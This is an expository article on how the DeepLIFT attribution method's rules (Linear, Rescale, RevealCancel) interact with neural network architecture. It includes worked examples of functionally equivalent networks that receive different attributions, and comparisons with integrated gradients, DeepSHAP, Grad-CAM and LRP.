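# How the architecture of a deep learning model changes the attributions produced by DeepLIFT

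## What DeepLIFT computes and where architecture enters

DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) explains a single prediction of a neural network. It compares the network's activity on the given input with its activity on a neutral input that the user chooses, and divides the difference in output among the input features. A group at Stanford University released a first version in 2016. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) set out the rules described below in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*.

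The number that each feature receives is its attribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define attributions formally in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. For a network that computes a function $F$, an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and a neutral input $x'$, the attributions are a list of numbers $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of $x_i$ to the prediction $F(x)$. The features are pixels in an image classifier and the letters at each position in a model of DNA. A positive attribution means that the feature raised the output relative to the neutral input, and a negative one means that it lowered the output. Attributions describe the model rather than the world, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that most attribution methods yield causal effects only under assumptions about the data that researchers rarely state and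 that rarely hold.

In *Not Just A Black Box*, which introduced the first version of DeepLIFT, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) said that people want attributions so that users can trust a model and scientists can make discoveries. Sundararajan and colleagues add that attributions can show a doctor which part of a scan led to a diagnosis, or help a developer find a bug or a rule simple enough to write down. DeepLIFT is used mostly in research. For instance, according to the review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), researchers have applied it to patches of colon cancer slides, but nobody has yet standardised it for clinical work.

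A neural network passes its input through a series of layers made up of units. A typical unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by weights, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Training sets the weights and biases, while the designer chooses the architecture, which consists of the types of layer and their sizes, order and connections. Designers usually choose an architecture for its accuracy, but several may be about equally accurate. A scientist who interprets the attributions from one of them therefore has reason to worry that the attributions from another would have highlighted different features.

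### Differences from a reference

Gradient times input, a common attribution method, scores a feature by multiplying its value by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the feature changes very slightly. Shrikumar and colleagues built DeepLIFT to fix two faults in this method. The first appears when the output saturates. In a network whose output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1 and then stays flat, both gradients are zero when both inputs equal 1. Deleting either input alone doesn't change the output, although the two together account for all of it. The second fault is a jump at thresholds. For a ReLU with a bias of −10, gradient times input gives the feature a score of zero while its value is below 10, then a score just over 10 as soon as the value passes 10, even though the output is still barely above zero.

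DeepLIFT replaces the infinitesimal change with a finite one. The user picks a reference, the neutral input, and runs it through the network, so that every unit $t$ has a reference activation $t^0$ as well as its activation on the real input. The difference-from-reference is

$$\Delta t = t - t^0 .$$

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be a set of units sufficient to compute $t$, such as the input features or one complete hidden layer. DeepLIFT assigns to each a contribution $C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t}$, under the requirement that

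$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} C_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \Delta t .$$

DeepLIFT's attributions to the input features add up to the model's output on the input minus its output on the reference. This follows from a property that Shrikumar and colleagues call summation-to-delta.

The choice of reference affects the attributions. For handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used an image of zeros, which matches the background. For DNA, they used either the average frequency of each letter or several shuffled copies of the sequence. A feature that equals its reference value has no difference to explain, so its attribution is zero however much the network depends on it. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, showed this effect in a network that classifies small photographs. With an all-black reference, DeepLIFT gave dark pixels low attributions even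 where they were part of the object. Averaging over 1,000 random training images as references removed most of that bias.

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) adapts DeepLIFT by changing only the reference, from a vector of zeros to an observed one, and keeps the original propagation rule. The pathology review recommends that researchers report their reference, try several, and check that the attributions sum as they should. Because attributions are sensitive to the reference, a comparison of architectures has to hold it fixed, or its effect will be mistaken for an effect of the architecture.

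To carry contributions back through many layers, DeepLIFT uses multipliers. A multiplier is a contribution divided by the change in the unit that made it:

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta t} = \frac{C_{\Delta x \Delta t}}{\Delta x} .$$

It plays the part of a derivative, with a finite step in place of an infinitesimal one. If the features $x_i$ feed a hidden layer of units $h_k$, and these feed an output $t$, the multipliers combine by a chain rule:

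$$m_{\Delta x_i \Delta t} = \sum_k m_{\Delta h_k \Delta t} \, m_{\Delta x_i \Delta h_k} .$$

If the rule for every layer satisfies summation-to-delta, the chain rule ensures that the whole network does too. This follows from multiplying both sides of the chain rule by $\Delta x_i$ and summing over all features. For each hidden unit, the terms $m_{\Delta x_i \Delta h_k} \Delta x_i$ sum to $\Delta h_k$, because the contributions to that unit add up to its change. This leaves the sum of $m_{\Delta h_k \Delta t} \Delta h_k$ over the hidden units, which is $\Delta t$. The chain rule also allows one backward pass to compute all the attributions.

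DeepLIFT's chain rule goes through the hidden units $h_k$, which are part of the architecture. Summation-to-delta fixes only the sum of the attributions. How that sum is divided among the features depends on the intermediate steps of the computation.

### The Linear, Rescale and RevealCancel rules

The chain rule needs a multiplier for each step from one layer to the next. In a weighted sum $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, the bias $b$ is the same for the input and the reference, so it cancels and $\Delta y = \sum_i w_i \Delta x_i$. Under the Linear rule, each $x_i$ contributes $w_i \Delta x_i$, so its multiplier is $w_i$. The rule applies to fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the previous layer, and to convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at each position of an image or sequence.

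A nonlinearity such as the ReLU has a single input, so that input must account for the entire change in output. The Rescale rule accordingly sets the multiplier to the ratio of the two changes,

$$m_{\Delta x \Delta y} = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x} .$$

When $x$ lies very close to its reference value the ratio becomes numerically unstable, and the gradient, which is its limit, takes its place.

A network with one unit illustrates the two rules. Let $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$, with reference $(0, 0)$ and input $(2, 1)$.

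1. On the reference the sum inside the ReLU is −1, and on the input it is 2. It has changed by 3.
2. The output is 0 on the reference and 2 on the input. It has changed by 2.
3. By the Rescale rule the multiplier across the ReLU is 2/3.
4. By the Linear rule the multipliers from $x_1$ and $x_2$ to the sum are both 1, so the chain rule gives each feature a multiplier of 2/3 to the output.
5. The attributions are $2 \times 2/3 = 4/3$ for $x_1$ and $1 \times 2/3 = 2/3$ for $x_2$.

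The DeepLIFT scores add up to 2, the change in output. Gradient times input gives scores of 2 and 1 instead, because the ReLU is active at $(2, 1)$ and both gradients equal 1. These total 3, which exceeds the change in output by 1 because the ReLU's output stays at 0 while the sum rises from −1 to the threshold.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found a compact way to write what happens in a deeper network. They proved that Rescale is ordinary backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients, with one substitution: the finite ratio replaces the derivative at every nonlinearity. For feature $i$ with reference value $\bar{x}_i$ the attribution is

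$$R_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \sum_{p} \Big( \prod w_p \prod g_p \Big),$$

where the sum runs over all paths $p$ from the feature to the output, $w_p$ stands for the weights along a path, and $g_p$ for the ratios at the nonlinearities on it. The formula puts the role of architecture in plain view. The layers and connections determine which paths exist and how many ratios lie on each, while training determines the weights. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (2026) makes the same observation in a proof about redundant features: DeepLIFT need not treat interchangeable features alike, because its multipliers depend on the learned weights and on the particular paths that lead from each feature to the output.

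Rescale also has a weakness, which shows up when a network computes the minimum of two numbers. A network can compute $\min(i_1, i_2)$ as $i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$. Take a reference of $(0, 0)$ and an input of $(5, 3)$. The ReLU's input and output are both 2, so its multiplier is 1, and $i_1$ contributes 5 to its output while $i_2$ contributes −3. The final subtraction leaves $i_1$ with $5 - 5 = 0$ and $i_2$ with 3. Rescale therefore gives all the credit to the smaller number, although the output would have been 0 if either number had stayed at 0.

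The RevealCancel rule treats the positive and negative contributions to a nonlinearity separately. It splits the change in the unit's input into a positive part $\Delta x^+$ and a negative part $\Delta x^-$, and for each part it takes the average of two effects, one measured before the other part arrives and one after. For the positive part,

$$\Delta y^+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[f(x^0 + \Delta x^- + \Delta x^+) - f(x^0 + \Delta x^-)\big],$$

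and the formula for $\Delta y^-$ has the two parts exchanged. Each part then has its own multiplier, $\Delta y^+ / \Delta x^+$ or $\Delta y^- / \Delta x^-$. In the example the positive part is 5 and the negative part −3. Adding 5 to nothing raises the ReLU's output by 5, and adding it after the −3 raises the output by 2, so the positive part receives 3.5. The negative part receives −1.5 by the same arithmetic. After the final subtraction $i_1$ and $i_2$ have 1.5 each, half the minimum apiece.

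Rescale is sometimes a better choice than RevealCancel. If a unit stays below its threshold because its input is only noise, Rescale passes no credit back through it, whereas RevealCancel may credit the positive part of the noise. Shrikumar and colleagues found that replacing RevealCancel with Rescale in various layers made attributions worse on handwritten digits. On simulated DNA, however, they got the cleanest results by using Rescale in the convolutional layers and RevealCancel in the fully connected one. They suggest that the convolutional units there detect short patterns, and that a detector that has not fired should receive no credit. The best rule for a layer that both rules cover may therefore depend on what the layer does in a particular network, and a description of DeepLIFT in a methods section is incomplete without the name of the rule.

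### Which output to score

Classifiers usually end in a function that turns raw scores into probabilities, such as a sigmoid for a yes-or-no question or a softmax for a choice among several classes. Shrikumar and colleagues advise users to compute attributions for the raw score, called the logit, instead of the probability. In an example from their 2016 paper, the logit is $x_1 + x_2$ and both features are 0 on the reference, where the sigmoid gives 0.5. With $x_1 = 100$ and $x_2 = 0$, the sigmoid gives almost exactly 1, and $x_1$ receives an attribution of 0.5. With both features at 100, the probability is still almost exactly 1, so the two features share the same 0.5 and the attribution of $x_1$ falls to 0.25. Its attribution for the logit is 100 in both cases, because $x_1$ contributes to the logit in the same way.

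With a softmax output, adding the same amount to every class's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a feature that raises every logit equally should score zero. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore take a feature's contribution to each class's logit and subtract the mean of its contributions across all classes. Using logits also matters when comparing architectures, because attributions computed on probabilities could differ merely because one network gives more extreme probabilities than another.

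### Integrated gradients, DeepSHAP and Grad-CAM

Few researchers have varied architecture while using DeepLIFT itself. Much of the relevant evidence comes from three other methods, some more closely related to DeepLIFT than others.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, adds up gradients along the straight line from the reference $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha .$$

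The attributions from integrated gradients also sum to the change in output. In the one-unit example, the ReLU is active along the last two thirds of the line, so integrated gradients gives 4/3 and 2/3, the same as Rescale. In deeper networks the two methods often give different attributions, because Rescale averages the slope at each nonlinearity separately and then multiplies the averages, whereas integrated gradients averages the slope of the whole network. Still, Ancona and colleagues found the two highly correlated on most of the image and text models they tried, except for a recurrent network with multiplicative gates. Integrated gradients needs more computation, about 20 to 300 evaluations of the network compared with DeepLIFT's single backward pass. But it depends only on the function that the network computes, so if it gives different attributions for two networks when computed accurately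 and with the same reference, the networks must compute different functions.

DeepSHAP is much more closely related to DeepLIFT. It estimates Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. To find a feature's Shapley value, one switches the features from their reference values to their actual values one at a time, records how much the output changes when this feature switches, and averages that change over all possible orders. In the one-unit example, $x_1$ adds 1 if it switches first and 2 if it switches second, which averages to 3/2, and $x_2$ receives 1/2. Rescale gave 4/3 and 2/3, which are close to the Shapley values but not equal to them. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes DeepLIFT as a biased estimator of Shapley values for this reason, and attributes the bias to the chain rule and the approximations made at each layer.

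The original Deep SHAP, from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), redefined DeepLIFT's multipliers in terms of Shapley values and passed them back through the network, using the average input as its only reference. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, corrected this use of a single average reference. They proved that one should compute attributions against each of many references and average the results, which generally gives a different answer from computing them once against the average input. They also showed how DeepLIFT's rules relate to Shapley values. Rescale computes the exact Shapley value for a nonlinearity with all its inputs treated as one group, and RevealCancel does so with the inputs split into a positive and a negative group. Because DeepSHAP is built on DeepLIFT, findings about how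 architecture affects DeepSHAP are directly relevant to DeepLIFT, though the effects may differ in size because DeepSHAP also averages over references.

Grad-CAM is less closely related to DeepLIFT. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) designed it for convolutional networks, whose layers produce feature maps, grids that record where in the image a pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each map of the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class's logit with respect to that map, adds up the weighted maps and discards the negative values. The result is a coarse picture of where the evidence for a class lies, 14 by 14 cells in two standard networks of the time. Unlike DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM uses no reference, its values do not sum to a change in output, and its resolution is that of the chosen layer. Architecture therefore affects Grad-CAM in ways that have no counterpart in DeepLIFT,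 and a Grad-CAM result is at best a hint about how DeepLIFT behaves.

### Three routes from architecture to attributions

Architecture can change DeepLIFT's attributions because the same function is implemented differently, because a type of layer needs its own rule, or because a retrained network has learned a different function. Testing each explanation requires a different kind of evidence.

An engineer can rebuild a trained network from different layers without changing its output for any input. The two networks are then functionally equivalent, so any difference between their attributions comes from the attribution method, not from what the network has learned. Sundararajan and colleagues showed with a counterexample that DeepLIFT can produce such differences. A single pair of networks with provably equal outputs and unequal attributions is enough to prove that the effect exists, but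 estimating its usual size requires measurements on realistic networks that have been rewritten without retraining.

DeepLIFT's Linear rule covers weighted sums, and its two rules for nonlinearities cover functions of one input. None of these rules directly applies to units in some architectures that take the largest of several inputs or multiply two inputs together, and summation-to-delta does not determine how the inputs should share the credit. In 2017 Shrikumar and colleagues listed maximum operations and recurrent networks among their open questions. Software developers therefore have to choose how to handle these operations, and finding out what they chose requires reading the code and testing it on networks that contain the layer. Adding up the attributions is a useful test because a wrong total proves that something has failed, but many bad ways of dividing the credit also produce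 the right total.

Changing the architecture usually also means retraining, and the new network may rely on different features than the old one did. If it does, DeepLIFT should give different attributions, since identical ones would hide a real difference. But two networks with the same architecture can also end up with different weights, because training started from different random values or took the data in a different order. A comparison of retrained networks therefore needs several training runs of each architecture, so that the difference between architectures can be compared with the variation between runs of the same architecture. Even a difference well beyond chance does not show which network's attributions are right, so researchers test that on data built so that the answer is known in advance.

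For their digit classifier, Shrikumar and colleagues replaced pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring values (often by their maximum), with convolutions that skip positions, and they report no loss of accuracy. This one change can remove an operation that has no settled rule. It also alters the paths along which multipliers combine and requires retraining the network. If the attributions then changed, DeepLIFT alone would not be enough to explain why. A difference in integrated gradients between the two networks would show that they had learned different functions, but not how much of the change in DeepLIFT's attributions came from the learning and how much from the wiring.

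## Mathematical evidence: the same function built from different layers

An attribution method has implementation invariance if it always gives the same attributions to functionally equivalent networks, which are networks that produce the same output for every input. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) used a pair of small networks to show that DeepLIFT lacks this property. A year later, Sundararajan and colleagues made the property an axiom for attribution methods in general. They reasoned that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the input features, a definition that doesn't involve the layers in between.

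The scores that follow are hand calculations from the rules that Shrikumar and colleagues printed in 2017, not figures quoted from the papers.

### Gradients and finite ratios

The gradient of a function at a point depends only on the function's values near that point. Two networks that give the same output for every input therefore have the same gradients, except perhaps exactly at a kink, where there is no single slope. Software computes the gradient by working backwards through the hidden layers, but the chain rule guarantees the same result for any layers that produce the same function. Integrated gradients adds up gradients, so it also has implementation invariance.

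Sundararajan and colleagues explain the loss of invariance in DeepLIFT by saying that the chain rule fails for its finite ratios. For an input $x$, a hidden value $h$ and an output $t$, their claim is that in general

$$\frac{\Delta t}{\Delta x} \neq \frac{\Delta t}{\Delta h} \cdot \frac{\Delta h}{\Delta x} .$$

Taken literally, this is wrong, because if $x$, $h$ and $t$ are single numbers then $\Delta h$ cancels and the two sides are equal. The problem also can't appear in a network with only one input feature, since summation-to-delta gives that feature the whole change in output. It can arise only when at least two features meet at a nonlinearity. The total of their attributions is still fixed, but its division between them depends on the hidden units' values on the reference and on the input, which may differ between two equivalent networks.

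### A pair of equivalent networks

The 2017 counterexample consists of the networks

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),$$

$$g(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

The two networks compute the same function. When $x_1$ is at least 1, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ both equal $x_1 - 1$, and the rest of the computation is the same. When $x_1$ is below 1, the first expression is negative and the second is 0. Both networks then subtract $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, which is never negative, so the result is at most 0 and the outer ReLU returns 0.

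The output rises from 0 at the reference $(0, 0)$ to 1 at the input $(3, 1)$. The Rescale rule scales the contributions passing through each ReLU by the ratio of its output change to its input change, which gives the following attributions.

| Step | Network $f$ | Network $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Inner ReLU for $x_1$, reference to input | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 |
| Multiplier across it | 3/3 = 1 | 2/3 |
| Inner ReLU for $x_2$, reference to input | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
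| Multiplier across it | 1 | 1 |
| Value entering the outer ReLU | −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Multiplier across the outer ReLU | 1/2 | 1 |
| Attribution of $x_1$ | 3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1.5 | 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2 |
| Attribution of $x_2$ | −1 × 1 × 1/2 = −0.5 | −1 × 1 × 1 = −1 |

Both columns add up to 1, as they must. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks. Rescale gives a different result for $g$ because its ratio for the outer ReLU depends only on the values at the reference and at the final input. As the input moves in a straight line from the reference to $(3, 1)$, the value entering the outer ReLU in $f$ rises steadily from −1 to 1. The unit is active for half of the way, so its average slope is 1/2, the same as the ratio. In $g$ the value starts at 0, falls to −1/3 while $x_1$ is still below its threshold, and then climbs to 1. The unit is again active for half of the way, so its average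 slope is still 1/2, but the ratio is 1.

How much this matters varies a great deal with the input. Replace the 1 in both networks by a positive number $c$, and let the input be $(a, b)$ with $b$ positive and $a - b$ larger than $c$. The attribution of $x_1$ is then $a - ac/(a-b)$ in $f$ and $a - c$ in $g$, so the gap between them is

$$\frac{bc}{a - b} .$$

For the input $(30, 10)$ and $c = 1$, $x_1$ receives 28.5 in one network and 29 in the other. The gap is still one half, but it is now small relative to the attributions. For $(3, 1.9)$, where the output is only just above zero, $x_1$ receives 0.27 in one network and 2 in the other. For a fixed input, the gap is proportional to $c$, so it is zero when there is no bias.

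The networks $f$ and $g$ have the same architecture. Each has two hidden ReLU units and one output ReLU, connected in the same way with the same weights. They differ only in the position of a bias of −1, which is on the output unit in $f$ and on a hidden unit in $g$. Sundararajan and colleagues warned that when an architecture has more freedom than a function requires, several parameter settings may represent that function, and training may arrive at any of them, depending on the initial weights. Two training runs could therefore produce the same function but different DeepLIFT scores. The best-known argument that architecture affects DeepLIFT is thus strictly about parameters, though rewriting a network in different layers can produce the same effect.

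The pair also shows that the effect has no upper limit. A network that computes $f - g$ outputs 0 for every input, yet Rescale gives its features attributions of −0.5 and 0.5 at $(3, 1)$. Adding $K(f - g)$ to the output of any network that has these two features among its inputs leaves the function unchanged for every value of $K$, but shifts their attributions at that input by $-0.5K$ and $0.5K$. With $K$ at 1,000, each shift has a size of 500, which would obscure the original scores. Nobody would train such a network on purpose, and the construction doesn't show how large the differences are in ordinary networks, but it does rule out a general guarantee that they are small.

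### RevealCancel and redundant linear layers

The version of DeepLIFT that Sundararajan and colleagues first criticised had no RevealCancel rule. This rule treats the positive and negative contributions to a nonlinearity separately, and with it DeepLIFT produces the same attributions for both networks in their 2017 pair of equivalent networks.

In $f$, the outer ReLU's input starts at −1 and changes by a positive part of 3 and a negative part of −1. Adding the positive part first raises the output from 0 to 2, and adding it last raises the output from 0 to 1, so its attribution is the average, 1.5. Adding the negative part first changes nothing, and adding it last lowers the output by 1, so its attribution is −0.5. In $g$, the input starts at 0 and the parts are 2 and −1. Each part changes the output by the same amounts as in $f$, so the attributions are again 1.5 and −0.5.

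RevealCancel gives $f$ and $g$ the same attributions because it computes the exact Shapley values of the two features in both networks. It does so because $x_1$ makes up the whole positive part and $x_2$ the whole negative part. Shapley values depend only on the function's outputs when each feature is set to either its reference or its actual value, and these outputs are the same for $f$ and $g$. This reasoning no longer applies when several features share a part or a later layer mixes the parts.

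The minimum of two numbers can be computed as $i_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(i_1 - i_2)$. With input $(3, 1)$ and reference $(0, 0)$, the ReLU receives a positive part of 3 from $i_1$ and a negative part of −1 from $i_2$. RevealCancel gives each number an attribution of 0.5, half the minimum.

Inserting a linear layer between the subtraction and the ReLU, with a single unit that multiplies its input by 1, leaves the function unchanged but changes the attributions. The printed Linear rule assigns a contribution to the positive or negative part by the sign of the net change in the unit it comes from. The difference $i_1 - i_2$ has changed by 2, which is positive, so the rule puts everything that comes out of it, the 3 and the −1, in the positive part. The ReLU then receives a positive part of 2 and no negative part, so its multiplier is 1, and the attributions become 3 − 3 = 0 for $i_1$ and 1 for $i_2$.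 Rescale gives 0 and 1 with or without the extra layer.

The two rules fail on different pairs of networks. Rescale's scores change when a bias moves, and RevealCancel's change when a redundant layer is added. Neither set of scores for the minimum is absurd. Sundararajan and colleagues note that, for the same function, integrated gradients credits only the smaller input while the Shapley value gives each input half the credit, and they call a preference between the two somewhat subjective. But each of those methods gives the same scores however the function is built, whereas RevealCancel switches from one answer to the other when a layer that multiplies by 1 is added.

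The order in which a network combines its inputs can also change the attributions. A network can compute the minimum of three numbers as $\min(\min(a, b), c)$ or $\min(a, \min(b, c))$. For the input $(3, 2, 1)$ with a reference of zeros, RevealCancel gives 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 with the first wiring and 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 with the second. The input that joins last gets half of the credit. The Shapley values are one third each, and Rescale assigns all the credit to the smallest number under both wirings.

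Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older method, has a related weakness. Like DeepLIFT, it passes scores backwards layer by layer, but it divides up the output itself instead of a change from a reference. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) demonstrated the weakness on a full-sized image classifier in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*. They arranged four photographs in a grid and gave each its own classification head, with no connection to the other three, so any credit a head assigned to another photograph was an error. They then inserted a linear layer in front of the classifier. Most of its units reproduced the original computation. Two extra units added up all the activity from the disconnected photographs, one with a plus sign and one with a minus sign, so they cancelled in the next layer and the output stayed the same. But the variant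 of LRP they tested passes credit back only through positive contributions, and after the change nearly all of it went to photographs that could not affect the output.

The same trick works on one of DeepLIFT's rules in a small example, though Rao and colleagues did not test DeepLIFT in this way. Let $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + p + n)$, where the linear units $p = x_2$ and $n = -x_2$ cancel, and take the input $(1, 3)$ with a reference of zeros. The output is 1, and $x_2$ has no influence on it. Under Rescale, the two paths from $x_2$ have multipliers of 1 and −1, which add up to 0, so $x_1$ correctly receives the entire 1. Under RevealCancel, the ReLU's input has a positive part of 4 and a negative part of −3, whose contributions to the output are 2.5 and −1.5. Their multipliers are therefore 2.5/4 = 0.625 and −1.5/−3 = 0.5. As a result, $x_1$ receives only 0.625, and $x_2$, which should receive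 0, gets 3 × 0.625 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.375.

### Rewrites that leave Rescale unchanged

Engineers often rewrite trained networks, mostly to make them faster, and most of these rewrites don't change the attributions under Rescale. The multiplier of a linear layer is its weight matrix. If one layer with weights $W$ is split into two with weights $W_1$ and $W_2$, where $W = W_2 W_1$ and there is no nonlinearity in between, the chain rule multiplies the two matrices and recovers $W$. Merging two consecutive linear layers preserves the multiplier for the same reason.

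Batch normalisation is the commonest practical case. It is a layer that standardises a unit's values during training and, once training is over, applies the fixed formula

$$y = \gamma \, \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

in which $\mu$, $\sigma$, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are constants. This is a linear function with multiplier $\gamma/\sigma$. An engineer who folds it into the linear layer just before it multiplies that layer's weights by $\gamma/\sigma$ and adjusts the bias. Every ReLU then receives the same values as before, both on the input and on the reference, and the Rescale scores stay the same. LRP is less forgiving. Rao and colleagues note that its scores may depend on whether one merges batch normalisation with a neighbouring layer or turns it into a small convolution, and they had to settle on one treatment for their experiments.

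More generally, replacing any part of a network that has one scalar input and one scalar output with another part, however complex, that computes the same function does not change the Rescale scores. Summation-to-delta requires the multiplier of the whole part to equal its output change divided by its input change, and those two changes are the same for both versions. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ equals $z$, so a pair of ReLUs can replace a plain connection. If $z$ goes from −1 to 2, the first ReLU contributes 2/3 to the multiplier and the second contributes 1/3, which add up to the plain connection's multiplier of 1.

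This principle does not cover the bias in $f$ and $g$ because $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ are different functions of $x_1$. At $x_1 = 0$, the first is −1 and the second is 0. The networks are equivalent only because the outer ReLU, which combines $x_1$ and $x_2$, removes the difference. Moving a bias across a ReLU can therefore change the scores when the equivalence depends on a later operation. A rewrite leaves the Rescale scores unchanged if every ReLU that combines features still receives the same values, up to a positive scale factor, and the functions connecting those ReLUs stay the same.

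RevealCancel needs more care because even a redundant linear layer can change its scores. Merging consecutive linear layers before computing the scores removes this source of variation, but the scores still depend on the order of combination.

### Depth, biases and the case where the dependence disappears

Attributions don't shrink as a network gets deeper, because they must add up to the change in output. Each ReLU along a path multiplies the path's contribution by a ratio, the slope of the ReLU between two points. This ratio lies between 0 and 1, so each ReLU can only preserve or reduce the contribution. Ten ratios of one half, for example, would leave a path with about a thousandth of the product of its weights. In a deeper network, larger weights or more paths must therefore make up for the smaller product of ratios.

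Adding a layer of ReLUs does not necessarily change the Rescale scores either. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{ReLU}(z)) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, a second ReLU directly after the first has a ratio of output change to input change of 1 whenever its input differs from the reference value. Any number of ReLUs can be added this way without changing the scores. In contrast, $f$ and $g$ have the same number of layers but different scores, so the number of layers is not what determines the scores.

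A ReLU's ratio is strictly between 0 and 1 only if the unit is active on one of the input and the reference and inactive on the other, with the inactive value strictly below the threshold. The ratio is 1 if the ReLU is active on both and 0 if it is inactive on both, which matches its slope in each case. If no ReLU in the network switches between active and inactive, the network is linear from the reference to the input, and Rescale, integrated gradients and the gradient times the difference from the reference all give the same scores. Depth can matter indirectly by adding units that may switch, but whether they do depends on the biases, the weights and the distance between the input and its reference.

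Ancona and colleagues identified a class of networks in which this source of disagreement disappears. The basic form of LRP equals gradient times input if all the nonlinearities are ReLUs. It also equals DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule if the reference is all zeros, the network has no biases, and every nonlinearity returns 0 for an input of 0. A ReLU network without biases meets both sets of conditions when the reference is all zeros, so DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule then equals gradient times input.

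The reason is short. With no biases, an input of zeros produces zeros at every unit, so the Rescale ratio for a ReLU that receives $z$ is

$$\frac{\mathrm{ReLU}(z) - 0}{z - 0},$$

which is 1 if $z$ is positive and 0 if it is negative. This is exactly the slope of the ReLU at $z$. Every finite ratio has turned into a derivative, the ordinary chain rule applies, and the result depends only on the function. Within this class functionally equivalent networks receive the same Rescale scores, however differently their designers arranged the layers. Integrated gradients coincides with them as well, because scaling the input of such a network scales its output by the same factor and the gradient stays constant along the line from zero.

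The conditions for guaranteed invariance are strict. Tanh returns 0 for 0, so a tanh network without biases satisfies the second set of conditions and DeepLIFT agrees with LRP. But at $z = 2$ the ratio of tanh's output to its input is 0.48 while its slope is 0.07, so neither method equals gradient times input there and the result does not guarantee invariance. Most networks in use have biases, and batch normalisation adds them even when the convolutions have none. Some applications, such as models of DNA, need a reference other than zeros. Using only networks with guaranteed invariance also gives something up, because DeepLIFT then equals gradient times input, the method whose faults it was meant to repair. Those faults do not arise in these networks, because thresholds away from zero need biases.

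The guarantee doesn't extend to RevealCancel, which Ancona and colleagues left out of their analysis. The network for the minimum of two numbers has only a ReLU, no biases and a reference of zeros, but adding a layer that multiplies by 1 still changed its RevealCancel scores.

### Shifting the input

A bias can also absorb a change in how the data are coded, and here the reference causes the trouble. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, considered two networks that differ only in this respect. A unit in the first layer of network 1 computes $w^\top x + b$. Network 2 receives every input shifted by a constant $m$, and its first-layer biases are $b - w^\top m$ instead of $b$. Then

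$$w^\top (x + m) + b - w^\top m = w^\top x + b,$$

so from the first layer onwards the two networks do the same thing. They have the same weights, the same outputs for corresponding inputs and the same gradients. They are not functionally equivalent in the strict sense, because they expect different inputs, and Kindermans and colleagues proposed a separate property, input invariance, for methods whose scores survive such a shift.

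"The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods" compares two networks that classify handwritten digits. The first has three layers of 1,024 ReLUs and was trained on pixels coded from 0 to 1, and the second was built for pixels coded from −1 to 0. Both had an accuracy of 98.3%. Gradient times input produced different pictures for the two networks, as did integrated gradients with a reference of zeros. Integrated gradients with a black image as its reference gave identical pictures, because black is the lowest pixel value in the data and changes from 0 to −1 with the coding. When the images were shifted by a checkerboard pattern, a uniformly black reference did not shift with them, and the checkerboard appeared in the attributions. The paper also constructs a shift intended to make gradient times input show a hand-drawn cat as the explanation for a digit.

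The experiment did not include DeepLIFT, but its effect on DeepLIFT follows from the method's rules. If the reference shifts by the same $m$ as the input, every unit keeps its activations on both the input and the reference, so the multipliers and attributions stay the same. If the reference remains at zero, both the differences $x_i - x'_i$ and the reference activations change. For example, for the single unit $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ with input $(2, 1)$ and reference $(0, 0)$, Rescale gives scores of 4/3 and 2/3. Suppose both features increase by 1 and the bias becomes −3 to compensate. The scores are still 4/3 and 2/3 if the reference moves to $(1, 1)$. If it stays at $(0, 0)$, the sum inside the ReLU goes from −3 to 2, so the multiplier is 2/5 and the scores become 1.2 and 0.8.

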